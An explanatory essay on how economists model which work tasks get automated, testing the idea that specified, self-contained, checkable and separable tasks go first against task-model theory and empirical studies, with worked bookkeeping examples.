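# Does automation depend on whether a task can be encapsulated? The task-based approach and the evidence of Brynjolfsson and colleagues

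## What it means for a task to be encapsulated

A task is *encapsulated* if someone can write it out as a self-contained specification, hand it over and check the result. Economists who study automation want to know which work machines will take over. One common answer is that machines take over encapsulated tasks first, while work that depends on context and unwritten experience stays with people.

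"Encapsulated" is a label for related claims that different authors make in different terms. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist whose work with co-authors supplies much of the evidence, does not appear to use the word. He and his colleagues mostly write of "codified" and "tacit" knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) also call knowledge "alienable" when one party can transfer it to another.

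### Four conditions

The claim combines four conditions. A task is *specified* if someone can write down, before the work begins, what counts as done or how to do it. It is *self-contained* if all the information needed to do it can be handed over with it. It is *checkable* if checking the result takes far less effort than doing the work. It is *separable* if a firm can remove it from a job without making the rest of the job worse or more expensive.

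On the last day of the month, a bookkeeper at a small manufacturer might have to match the month's bank entries to invoices and settle a disputed bill with a supplier the firm has dealt with for twenty years.

The matching meets all four conditions fairly well. It is done when every bank entry has either an invoice beside it or a place on a list of exceptions. The bank statement and the invoice file hold nearly everything she needs. A colleague can check the result in minutes by confirming that the totals agree, although two payments of the same size could be swapped without changing the totals. If the firm gave the matching to software or an outside service, the rest of her work would change little.

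The dispute meets hardly any of them. The supplier has billed for a full delivery, but the warehouse counted it short. She could be told to "pay a fair amount and stay on good terms", but that gives nobody a way to tell when the work is finished. She needs to know, among other things, about a favour the supplier did during a shortage and how its owner takes bad news, and none of that is in a file. The firm will know the agreed sum the same afternoon, but it may not learn whether the sum was right until it needs a rush order a year later, if ever. She will also use what she learns on the phone when she places the next order, so if somebody else makes the call, she will place that order without that knowledge.

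A small change to either task can make it meet some of the conditions but not others. If a customer pays three invoices with one transfer, less a discount that a salesman agreed by phone, the matching is still specified and checkable, but it is not self-contained until someone asks the salesman. If the bookkeeper notices which customers have begun to pay late by doing the matching herself, the task meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth. In the case of the disputed bill, a contract clause on short deliveries would make the amount specified and checkable, but the state of the relationship would be just as hard to write down.

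So the claim gives a clear forecast only when a task meets all four conditions or none of them. When a task meets some but not others, the claim's proponents have to say which condition matters most, and they disagree about that.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a unit of work that produces an output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe it as capital replacing labour in tasks that labour used to do. In complementary use, which some authors call augmentation, a person still does the task with help from AI.

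Both terms apply to tasks, and they become unclear when people apply them to jobs. If software takes over the matching, it has automated one task, and the bookkeeper, who now has more time for disputes, may become more valuable to the firm. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT economist David Autor (2026) distinguishes the two by what happens to expertise. He suggests that technology removed the expertise from ride-hailing while the drivers stayed, whereas in accounting it removed supporting tasks and the expertise stayed. He also points out that the same task can have different roles in different occupations.

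An exposure score measures how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. It does not measure adoption or job loss, though people often read it that way. According to the best-known estimates, from a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock that Imas cites in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and half or more of the tasks of roughly 19%. "Affect" is broad here. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, in which a task counts as exposed only if typical employers would cut human labour on a real share of its core, and mere assistance does not count.

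The scoring rule also matters. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) prompts a language model to break each task into two to five subtasks, rate each one, and label the whole task according to its "bottleneck", which the prompt defines as whatever takes up most of the worker's time. This rule is reasonable, but it would not count a five-minute phone call as a bottleneck even if everything else had to wait for it. Autor concludes that exposure to automation is not enough to tell automation and collaboration apart.

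### Rules, and knowing more than one can tell

The first condition has the longest history. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts his example that people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. With a police Identikit, a witness can build a likeness from drawn noses and hairlines, but only because she can already match each drawing against the face she remembers.

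Economists drew on this to distinguish codified from tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people have set down in texts, rules or procedures and can teach from them. Tacit knowledge is what people gain by practice and cannot fully state. Enrique Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes it as "practical, hard-to-codify skills critical to workplace success." Polanyi would probably have resisted this distinction, since he held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Someone following a written procedure for matching invoices, for example, must already be able to tell an invoice from a delivery note. I think the economists' distinction survives this objection in a weaker form, because it requires only that some tasks have rules explicit enough for a machine to follow.

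There is disagreement about why people cannot explain what they know, and the answer bears on automation. In *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, Pedro Serôdio separates knowledge that nobody has written down because it is not worth the effort from knowledge that nobody could write down because it depends on the senses or on judgement that cannot be reduced to rules. He puts sourdough baking partly in the second group. His more important example is chip manufacturing. When a manufacturer copies a process to a new plant with identical equipment and written procedures, the share of working chips can be tens of percentage points lower than at the original plant until the new plant's engineers learn to read the patterns of defects.

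*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) holds that the obstacle is always one of principle. Its evidence is the failure of expert systems, programs in which engineers spent decades trying to write specialists' knowledge as rules. But this history does not settle the question, because we would also expect decades of failure if the rules existed but were far too many to write.

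Autor, Levy and Murnane brought Polanyi's remark into the economics of automation in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They begin with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards, and argue that computers still work in the same way, by carrying out stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency. They call a task "routine" if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand the rules well enough to put them into code. A dull or frequent task can therefore be non-routine, as driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were by this definition.

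Crossing that distinction with the one between cognitive and manual work gives four cells, each with a prediction.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers largely replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others: computers strongly complement workers |
| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers largely replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little scope for either |

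The bookkeeper's two tasks fall on opposite sides of the top row. The three economists observe that computers had already taken over much of bookkeepers' calculating. They expected cheap computing to raise demand for work such as "responding to discrepancies", which fairly describes handling the disputed bill.

To test the predictions, they matched the US Labor Department's ratings of what each occupation requires to census and survey data on workers from 1960 to 1998. They expressed each kind of task input in percentiles of its 1960 distribution, so every series starts at 50. By 1998, non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, had risen to 62 and non-routine analytic work to 59. Routine cognitive work had fallen from about 53 in 1970 to 44. The shifts were larger in industries that computerised faster, and this link was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s,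 before computers had spread. The economists estimate that the model can explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

This is good evidence that computers and routine work were substitutes, though it is correlational. In the 1990s, growth in computer use accounted for only 4 to 12% of the differences between industries in how their task mix changed. The series for non-routine manual work fell furthest, from 50 to 41, although the theory predicted little effect there. Much of that fall came before 1980.

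Autor and colleagues also saw that firms could automate more tasks without any advance in computing. They cite Herbert Simon's point that a manual task that seems to need sight and judgement can often be automated if the firm controls the surroundings tightly enough. Similarly, cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work although they could not verify a signature or make conversation.

### When machines learn from examples

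The argument from rules depends on a programmer having to write them, and machine learning removes that step. Engineers collect many examples of the task, often with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody needs to know the rule, and usually nobody can work it out from the finished model either. Autor and colleagues noted in a 2003 footnote that pattern-recognising software was under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

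Since then, machines have learned to read handwriting, recognise faces and drive taxis through city traffic. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe such advances as overcoming Polanyi's paradox, Autor's later name for the difficulty of automating what people cannot explain. The economist Talamas updates the two-by-two table to reflect these advances, putting ordinary business software and traditional robots in the column for codifiable tasks, and AI and "physical AI" in the column once reserved for people.

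The first condition, that a task be specified, is met if someone can write down either how to do the task or what counts as having done it. Machine learning removes the need to write down how, because a system can learn that from examples, but the system still has to be trained towards a defined result. Nobody can explain how to recognise a face, but it is easy to say whether the name attached to a photograph is right, and those labels are enough to train on. For the disputed bill, nobody can write down either the method or what counts as done.

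Someone else may be able to state what a worker knows but cannot put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring. Language models wrote guidance based on experts' conversations, and it led to better responses than what the experts had articulated themselves. The guidance did not lead to high-quality responses when the models had very few conversations to learn from. The evidence comes from one tutoring task, but it suggests that some knowledge is tacit only for the person who holds it.

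If written rules no longer determine which tasks can be automated, the ability to check results may. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could specify the procedure, as in bookkeeping. For systems that learn, he argues, the best predictor is whether the result can be scored automatically. He writes that "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify", where Software 2.0 means neural networks produced by training and Software 1.0 means programs people write by hand.

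His reason is that a machine can practise such a task, provided the system can start a fresh attempt, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded by an automated process. Matching invoices qualifies, since a computer can run last month's statement thousands of times and score each attempt against the firm's closed accounts. The negotiation with the supplier does not, because it happens once and no program can score the result. Karpathy uses this to explain why AI has advanced fast in mathematics and code and more slowly in strategic or creative work and in tasks that need context and common sense. He allows that a system may still learn an unverifiable task by imitating people, or through skills that carry over from other training, and the tutoring result looks like an example of this.

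Checking during training also differs from checking in use. A developer needs an automatic score for millions of practice attempts, while the bookkeeper's employer needs to know whether this month's accounts are right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their theory on the employer's problem. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which stays high because it takes human time and experience. They argue that early AI products did well in chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge the output in seconds.

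The two accounts disagree about work that nobody can check cheaply. Karpathy expects AI to lag there. Catalini and colleagues expect some of this work to become cheap to automate anyway, and they expect competition to push firms to hand it to AI without checking the results. They call this region the "Runaway Risk Zone". If they are right, checkability is a much better guide to where automation is safe than to where it will happen. Their paper presents a model but does not test it, so for now the disagreement is between two predictions.

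Other versions of the claim combine the conditions differently. *The Foundations of Computational Management* (2024) scores tasks for automation on standardised input, well-defined rules, repetition and a verifiable outcome. These criteria cover the first three conditions and add frequency, which affects whether automation is profitable. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reverses the emphasis. It reports on a book in which three economists argue that the jobs most likely to survive AI are the messiest, not the hardest.

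Separability gets the least attention in these lists. The labour economist Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, would blame the habit of analysing work by task, because it separates each piece of work from its surroundings, where he thinks tacit knowledge is found. His evidence comes from factories. The engineers who install a new machine operate it first, then gradually hand it over to workers with less schooling. Those workers come to understand the machine in their own way, have great trouble explaining what they do, and often alter the equipment. A list of tasks written when the machine was installed would miss most of what they learn and change.

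Piore grants that mechanisation started with splitting up work. Following Marx, he argues that nobody could have imagined one machine to do everything a master pin maker did. Once the pin factory had divided the craft into drawing the wire, cutting it and pointing it, an engineer could design a machine for each step.

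## How economists model which tasks machines take over

After an engineer designs a machine that cuts wire for pins, the factory's owner still has to decide whether to buy it, which depends partly on how much the worker who cuts the wire earns. Economists' task model centres on this decision, and it has been the standard theory of automation since Autor, Levy and Murnane's 2003 paper. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives a full recent version.

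### The cost comparison

In the task model, a firm or a whole economy produces its output by getting many tasks done. For a smartphone these include designing it, making the camera and the screen, assembling the parts, keeping track of stock and selling the finished phones. If there are *M* tasks, and *y*(*x*) is how much of task *x* gets done, total output *y* is

y = [ (1/M) · Σ (M · y(x))^((λ−1)/λ) ]^(λ/(λ−1))

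where Σ adds up all the tasks. (Acemoglu and colleagues use an integral over a continuum of tasks, but a sum works the same way.) The elasticity of substitution, λ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it between 0 and 1, which means that tasks need each other. With two tasks in equal amounts and λ at 0.5, doubling one of them raises output by only a third, and no amount of it can more than double output.

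Either people or machines can do a task. With one kind of worker, the amount done is

y(x) = Aₗ · ψₗ(x) · ℓ(x) + Aₖ · ψₖ(x) · k(x)

Here ℓ(*x*) is the number of hours people spend on task *x*, and *k*(*x*) is the amount of capital (machines or software) used for it. ψₗ(*x*) is how much an hour of labour achieves in that task, and ψₖ(*x*) is how much a unit of capital achieves. If no machine can yet do the task, ψₖ(*x*) is zero. Aₗ and Aₖ scale the productivity of labour and capital across all tasks. The plus sign means that a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker within a task, though not across a whole job. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this assumption with the example of a robot and a person welding the same car part. The full model has many groups of workers, each with its own wage and its own ψ for every task.

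Now let *w* be the hourly wage, and choose units so that one unit of capital costs 1. Doing one unit of task *x* costs w / (Aₗ · ψₗ(x)) with a worker and 1 / (Aₖ · ψₖ(x)) with a machine. Firms choose whichever is cheaper, so machines take over the task when

1 / (Aₖ · ψₖ(x)) < w / (Aₗ · ψₗ(x))

Suppose the bookkeeper who matches bank entries to invoices and settles disputed bills earns $30 an hour, a unit of capital is one dollar's worth of software and support, and both *A*s equal 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

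| | Matching one entry | Settling one dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Done per hour of labour, ψₗ | 60 | 0.5 |
| Done per dollar of capital, ψₖ | 10 | 0.01 |
| Cost with the bookkeeper, w/ψₗ | $0.50 | $60 |
| Cost with the machine, 1/ψₖ | $0.10 | $100 |
| Cheaper | Machine | Bookkeeper |

Whether a firm automates a task depends on wages as well as on the task itself. If bookkeepers' pay doubled to $60 an hour, settling a dispute by hand would cost $120, so the firm would switch to the machine, which costs $100 per dispute.

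### Where encapsulation enters

Three of the four conditions for an encapsulated task affect the machine's side of the inequality, although none of the four appears in it. If a task is specified, engineers can program or train a machine to do it, so ψₖ(*x*) rises. If it is self-contained, the firm spends little on collecting the information the machine needs, and if it is checkable, the firm spends little on reviewing the result. We can write these last two expenses as a handover cost *h*(*x*) per unit of the task, so the machine's cost becomes 1 / (Aₖ · ψₖ(x)) + h(x).

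Separability is an assumption of the basic model, in which a firm can move any task from a worker to a machine without changing how well anyone does the other tasks. Some economists have since built models in which tasks depend on one another.

Suppose instead that only $2 of the machine's $100 cost per dispute is for computing, and the other $98 pays for the bookkeeper's time handing the dispute over. She needs more than three hours to write down the history with the supplier and check the proposed settlement, but could have made the calls herself in two. Cheaper computing barely helps, since even free computing would leave the $98. A higher wage no longer helps either, because it also makes the handover more expensive. At $60 an hour, the briefing and checking would cost $196, against $120 for settling the dispute by hand. The firm would use the machine only if the dispute became easier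 to hand over, perhaps because the firm had been keeping notes on the supplier.

In the task model, the encapsulation claim holds only if other things are equal. Firms can still automate a poorly encapsulated task if labour is expensive enough, or keep people on a well encapsulated one if the machine is expensive.

Acemoglu and colleagues use the same equations for offshoring, with imports in place of capital. They argue that it makes no difference to American workers whether robots at home or workers in Vietnam take over the assembly of a phone. This fits the idea of encapsulation well, because a firm that can hand over a task can generally choose between machines and workers abroad.

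### What it costs to build the machine

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied the cost comparison to computer vision, software that interprets images. In the US Labor Department's job descriptions, they found 420 tasks that this software might do, such as inspecting products for defects or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated what an equally accurate system would cost. They counted a task as worth automating for a firm if the system would cost less over five years than the labour it replaced.

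Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients for spoilage is about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera system that did it could save the bakery about $14,000 a year. In the main estimates, engineering a system costs $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year after that. If we count only wages and discount the future at 5% a year, as they do, a firm would need about 220 bakers to recover the engineering costs in five years, and it would still have to pay for data and computing. They call the point at which the machine becomes as cheap as people the *minimum viable scale*.

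Most firms are well below it. Svanberg and colleagues found that, at the costs of the time, only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to work worth automating. The share rose only to 49% when they assumed free data, free computing and a very small engineering team. Scale made the biggest difference. If one system could do a given task for the whole American economy, the share would be 88%.

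Spotting mouldy flour meets the conditions for an encapsulated task fairly well, and equally so in a corner bakery and a bread factory. Yet only the factory would buy a camera system to do it. A theory based only on the features of the task cannot explain that difference.

The 23% is a rough estimate. About 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, and the researchers had to extrapolate their costs from a formula based on less accurate systems. The people they surveyed were also not used to thinking about their work in terms of error rates. Still, changing the cost assumptions one at a time never raised the figure above 33%, and assuming that a system was twice as valuable as the worker it replaced raised it only to 30%. A more serious limit is that the study considered only systems that could replace the worker in a task, not those that do part of it.

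Several of the same researchers have since filled that gap in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which models a firm choosing how accurate a system to pay for. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as reaching good accuracy, because each further improvement needs much more data and computing than the last. Firms therefore often do best to accept lower accuracy and leave the hard cases to people. In radiology, for example, software might separate normal scans from abnormal ones and leave the finer diagnosis to the radiologist.

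In Li and colleagues' model, the share of the original labour that remains is δ(1 − *r*) + (1 − δ), where δ is the part of the task that involves vision and *r* is the share of that part's labour that the software saves. If half the task is visual and the software saves 80% of that half, people still do 60% of the work. Li and colleagues estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. They also conclude that standardised, simple tasks are better candidates than varied ones that need tacit knowledge. This agrees with the encapsulation claim, but they derive it from the costs of automation.

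Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at MIT, worked on both studies. In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a magazine column with Damian Saccocio, Thompson (2026) argues that a firm should judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction, and not by whether it can do the task in a demonstration. He accepts that language models have changed part of the calculation, because a firm can rent a general model and pay for each piece of text it processes instead of building its own system. Many text tasks are therefore probably closer to the case in which one system serves the whole economy than to the bakery.

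The cost of checking does not fall in the same way. In tests that Thompson reports, experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text tasks and could use the best models' work unchanged about two-thirds of the time. A firm's gain depends on how quickly someone can identify the third that needs changes. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. If checking takes ten minutes and a person redoes every third result, the average falls to thirty minutes. If checking takes fifty minutes, the average rises to seventy, and the firm would do better without the AI. Scale mattered most when building the system was the main expense, but ease of checking may matter more for rented models.

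### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025; first circulated in 2024) distinguishes easy-to-learn tasks from hard-to-learn ones, which is the closest the task model comes to the encapsulation claim. A task is *easy to learn* if there is a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple connection between actions and their outcomes, as in boiling an egg. In a *hard-to-learn* task, such as diagnosing and treating a persistent cough, the right action depends on many details of the context, and there is no objective measure of success from which a system could learn.

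The measure of success corresponds to checkability, and dependence on context is roughly what makes a task hard to specify and not self-contained. Acemoglu expects AI to bring some savings on hard tasks, but smaller ones than on easy tasks, partly because a system that can learn only by imitating people is unlikely to do much better than they do.

Acemoglu used the distinction between easy and hard tasks to lower his forecast of growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. For small changes, the gain is approximately the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average saving. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his four inputs: tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP, 23% of those are profitable to automate (the figure Svanberg and colleagues found for computer vision), the average cost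 saving is 27%, and labour's share of the value is 53.5%. Multiplying them gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then reduced the forecast to less than 0.53% because the evidence on savings came from easy tasks.

His worry about the evidence was reasonable. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues reviewed experiments on AI at work and rated the tasks on how much knowledge and context they require, how clear their goals are, and how much they depend on other tasks. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

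The size of the forecast is harder to defend, because the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and got 6.8%, about ten times as much. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, uses a similar approach for three scenarios up to 2030, which give productivity gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. In the last scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then.

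So far the national figures look closer to the low forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with data mostly up to June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appeared small and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. But this only weakly supports Acemoglu's forecast. The effect he predicts comes to 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in productivity, and a much larger effect that started slowly would look the same at this stage.

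Growth expectations have also risen. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but offer 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline. Their baseline is for GDP growth, so it isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's figure, but it is far higher than his inputs would allow. The 23% is probably his most outdated input, since it reflects the cost of building specialised vision systems before firms could rent general ones.

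### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

When machines take over some of a group's tasks, they affect its wages in two ways. The group's members compete for fewer tasks, which lowers their pay (the *displacement effect*). But the automated tasks also become cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of all the tasks that people still do, including those the group has kept. This *productivity effect* raises the group's pay.

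Acemoglu and colleagues first work this out for a simple economy in which workers cannot move into other groups' tasks. For group *g*, the formula is

d ln w_g = (1/λ) · (d ln y − d ln Γ_g)

The term on the left is the proportional change in the group's wage, and d ln *y* is the proportional rise in output. d ln Γ_g is the share of its tasks that the group has lost, weighted by how productive it was in them.

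Suppose λ is 0.5 and a group that earns a tenth of national income loses 10% of its tasks to machines that do them for 36% less. Other workers earn half of national income, and the rest goes to capital. In the model, output then rises by about 2%, and some of that increase pays for the machines. The group's wage changes by 2 × (2 − 10) = −16%. All other workers' wages rise by 4%, and the average wage rises by about 0.7%.

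If the machines were barely cheaper than the workers, the group would lose about 17%, the others would gain about 3%, and the average wage would not change. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It displaces as many people as a much more productive technology would, but creates hardly any gain to offset their loss. Easily encapsulated tasks may be prone to it, since a mediocre machine is often good enough to take them over.

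People also gain work when technology creates *new tasks*. Radiology became an occupation because engineers invented ways to see inside the body, and ride-hailing drivers depend on smartphones and satellite navigation. In the model, new tasks raise the wages of the people who do them and increase labour's share of national income, whereas automation reduces that share.

To measure these effects, Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and country of birth, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. In a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. In a group that gained 10% in new tasks, relative wages rose by 8.5% and hours rose by 26%. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups. These comparisons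 cannot show whether automation made workers as a whole better or worse off, because the productivity effect raises everyone's pay and so drops out when groups are compared.

The model also implies that tools that complement workers do not necessarily raise their pay. If every carpenter gets a better hammer, carpenters as a group get more done, but the price of their work falls. When λ is below 1 and carpenters cannot move to other tasks, the fall in price outweighs the extra output, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Workers can therefore lose income even if their task is hard to automate.

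### Why similar losses can have opposite effects

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to do a lot of routine work. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks compiled stock lists and calculated prices. Computers took over much of this work in both occupations, so the standard task model would predict similar changes in pay. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* compares what happened in the two occupations, with wages adjusted for inflation.

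| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by which tasks remained after automation. They assume that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its remaining tasks. The routine work of accounting clerks was the easier part of their job. Once software did it, they spent more of their time on problems that need training, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could earn more. For inventory clerks, the routine work was the harder part. What remained was mostly counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone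 can do, so more people could enter the occupation and wages fell.

Two occupations would not prove much, so Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303. They rated the expertise each task requires by the words in its description. Technical terms are rare in everyday English and usually belong to a particular field, so a description with many of them probably refers to expert work. The method does not use the words' meanings, but occupations that score high on it tend to pay more.

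They then compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. In occupations that lost expert tasks, relative wages fell and employment rose, while the opposite happened in occupations that lost inexpert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with both employment and pay rising in occupations that gained tasks.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The two sets of descriptions are worded differently, so the researchers had to use software to match sentences describing the same task, and it will sometimes have made mistakes. A task can also vanish from a description for reasons other than automation. Autor and Thompson mention that accounting clerks may instead have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Their model rules this out by assuming that when the price of an occupation's work falls, demand for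 it grows more than proportionally. But demand alone would not easily explain why pay and employment moved in opposite directions so consistently across hundreds of occupations.

They do not try to explain why jobs combine expert and inexpert tasks, but one of their examples suggests that encapsulation is part of the reason. Filing expense claims takes no special skill, but professionals who travel for work usually file their own because only they know what each expense was for. The task is easy to specify but not self-contained, so an expensive worker still does it.

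An accounting clerk in 1980 could not have predicted whether her occupation's pay would rise just from knowing exactly which of her tasks computers would take over. She would also have needed to know how her remaining tasks compared with those she would lose. Even a correct forecast for the occupation might have been wrong for her, because there were about half a million fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980, and the higher average wage covers only those who were still doing the job.

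## When tasks cannot be separated: chains, bottlenecks and bundles

The standard task model assumes that tasks are separable, but some are linked. For example, a bookkeeper who lets software match invoices may stop noticing which customers pay late. In some newer models that drop the assumption of separability, the links between tasks shift extra work to machines, while in others they keep the worker in the job.

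### Chains of steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it, then check the result and try again if it is wrong. She can also ask AI for the report, let it find the data and run the analysis along the way, and check only the report. They call a run of steps like this a *chain*.

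Each way of working has a cost in human time:

- by hand: tᴹ
- one step with AI: tᴬ / q
- a chain: tᴬ of the last step / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qᵣ)

Here tᴬ is the time to prompt the AI and check one attempt, and *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, so on average she needs 1/*q* attempts. A longer chain is more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed, but she checks each attempt only once.

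Suppose a bookkeeper prepares a monthly expense summary. She types in paper receipts, decides which accounts the unusual ones belong to, and writes up the totals. The numbers below come from Demirer and colleagues' three-step example, but the bookkeeping and the minutes are invented.

| | Typing in receipts | Placing odd receipts | Writing up totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, tᴹ | 25 min | 6 min | 8 min |
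| Prompting and checking once, tᴬ | 25 min | 3.5 min | 4 min |
| Chance of success, q | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Expected time with AI, tᴬ/q | 26.3 min | 11.7 min | 4.4 min |
| Cheaper on its own | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper | AI |

If the firm decides step by step, the summary takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and she checks only the summary, it takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes.

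AI is bad at placing odd receipts, and chaining only that step and the write-up would raise their combined time from 10.4 minutes to 14.8. The step belongs in the chain only because it comes between the typing, which AI does reliably, and the point where she checks the work. If she placed the odd receipts herself, she would have to check the typing separately, which takes as long as doing the typing herself.

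The saving depends heavily on what she can see in the summary. This chain fails about three times in four, so she rejects nearly three drafts for each one she accepts. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. They note that a somewhat longer check would not change the logic, and in this example it could take nine minutes instead of four before working step by step became the better choice. But if a receipt in the wrong account leaves the totals looking normal, she will accept a bad draft. A firm can safely put a step inside a chain only if mistakes in that step show up at the end.

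The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a job has two steps like placing the odd receipts and two that are easier for AI. Each easier step takes 8 minutes by hand, or 6 minutes per attempt with AI, which has a 70% chance of success. If the two kinds alternate, no chain is worthwhile, and using AI for a single easier step would take 8.6 minutes on average, so the person does the whole job by hand in 28 minutes. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI can do both in 12.2 minutes on average, and the whole job takes 24.2. An exposure score based on the share of tasks AI can do would be the same in both cases, because the steps are the same.

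Gradual improvements in AI can therefore have sudden effects. A firm may not change how it organizes work while the software improves several times, then hand a whole series of steps to AI once automating a longer chain becomes worthwhile.

### Do people use AI in runs?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used human ratings of whether AI could do each task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. To find out which tasks people use AI for, they used Anthropic's records of what people do with its chatbot, Claude. They also needed the order of the tasks, which O*NET does not give, so they asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks into the most reasonable sequence.

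They also used the Process Classification Framework, a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners recorded 13,482 steps in the order they perform them. The catalogue has no information on AI, so the researchers matched each step to the most similar O*NET task and copied that task's labels. Many steps had no good match, so only 4% count as done with AI, compared with 13% of O*NET tasks.

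The model predicts that the steps people do with AI come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the catalogue. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random, although most runs were a single step.

It also predicts that people are more likely to use AI for a task if they use it for the tasks next to it. Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task just before, and the same was true of the task just after. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. In those comparisons, tasks two places away made no difference. They should have mattered almost as much if the result only reflected some occupations having keener users, so that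 explanation is unlikely. Neighbouring tasks may also resemble each other in ways the categories miss, which is harder to rule out.

The third prediction is that people use less AI where the exposed steps are scattered, even if the share of exposed steps is the same. The catalogue supports this. Where exposed steps were one standard deviation more scattered, the share of steps done with AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O*NET the effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. The researchers attribute this difference to the catalogue having the real order of the steps, while the O*NET order is a language model's guess. This is plausible, but in their own checks the language model recovered known sequences fairly well. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear effect in O*NET, but it controlled for a narrower measure of exposure than the one it used to measure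 scatter. The estimate may therefore have mixed up how much of a job was exposed with how the exposed tasks were arranged.

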